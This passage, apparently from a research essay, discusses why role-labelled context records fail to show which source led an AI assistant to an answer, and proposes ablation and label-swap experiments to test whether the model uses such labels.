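The second column is empty because knowledge from the weights never had a source label, a problem that citation methods also face. Even for text in the context, a perfect record of roles doesn't show which source an answer used. If an assistant recommends a vegetarian restaurant, the record may contain the lunch order, the inference and a profile page that mentions a meat-free diet, all correctly labelled. Any of them could have led to the recommendation, or the model may suggest such restaurants often.

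An experimenter could remove each entry in turn and ask the question again. To test whether the model uses the label, they could change only the word "inference" in entry 42 to "statement". If the assistant recommends the restaurant just as firmly in both versions, it is ignoring the label, and fine-tuning on varied combinations of sources may help more than a more detailed record.
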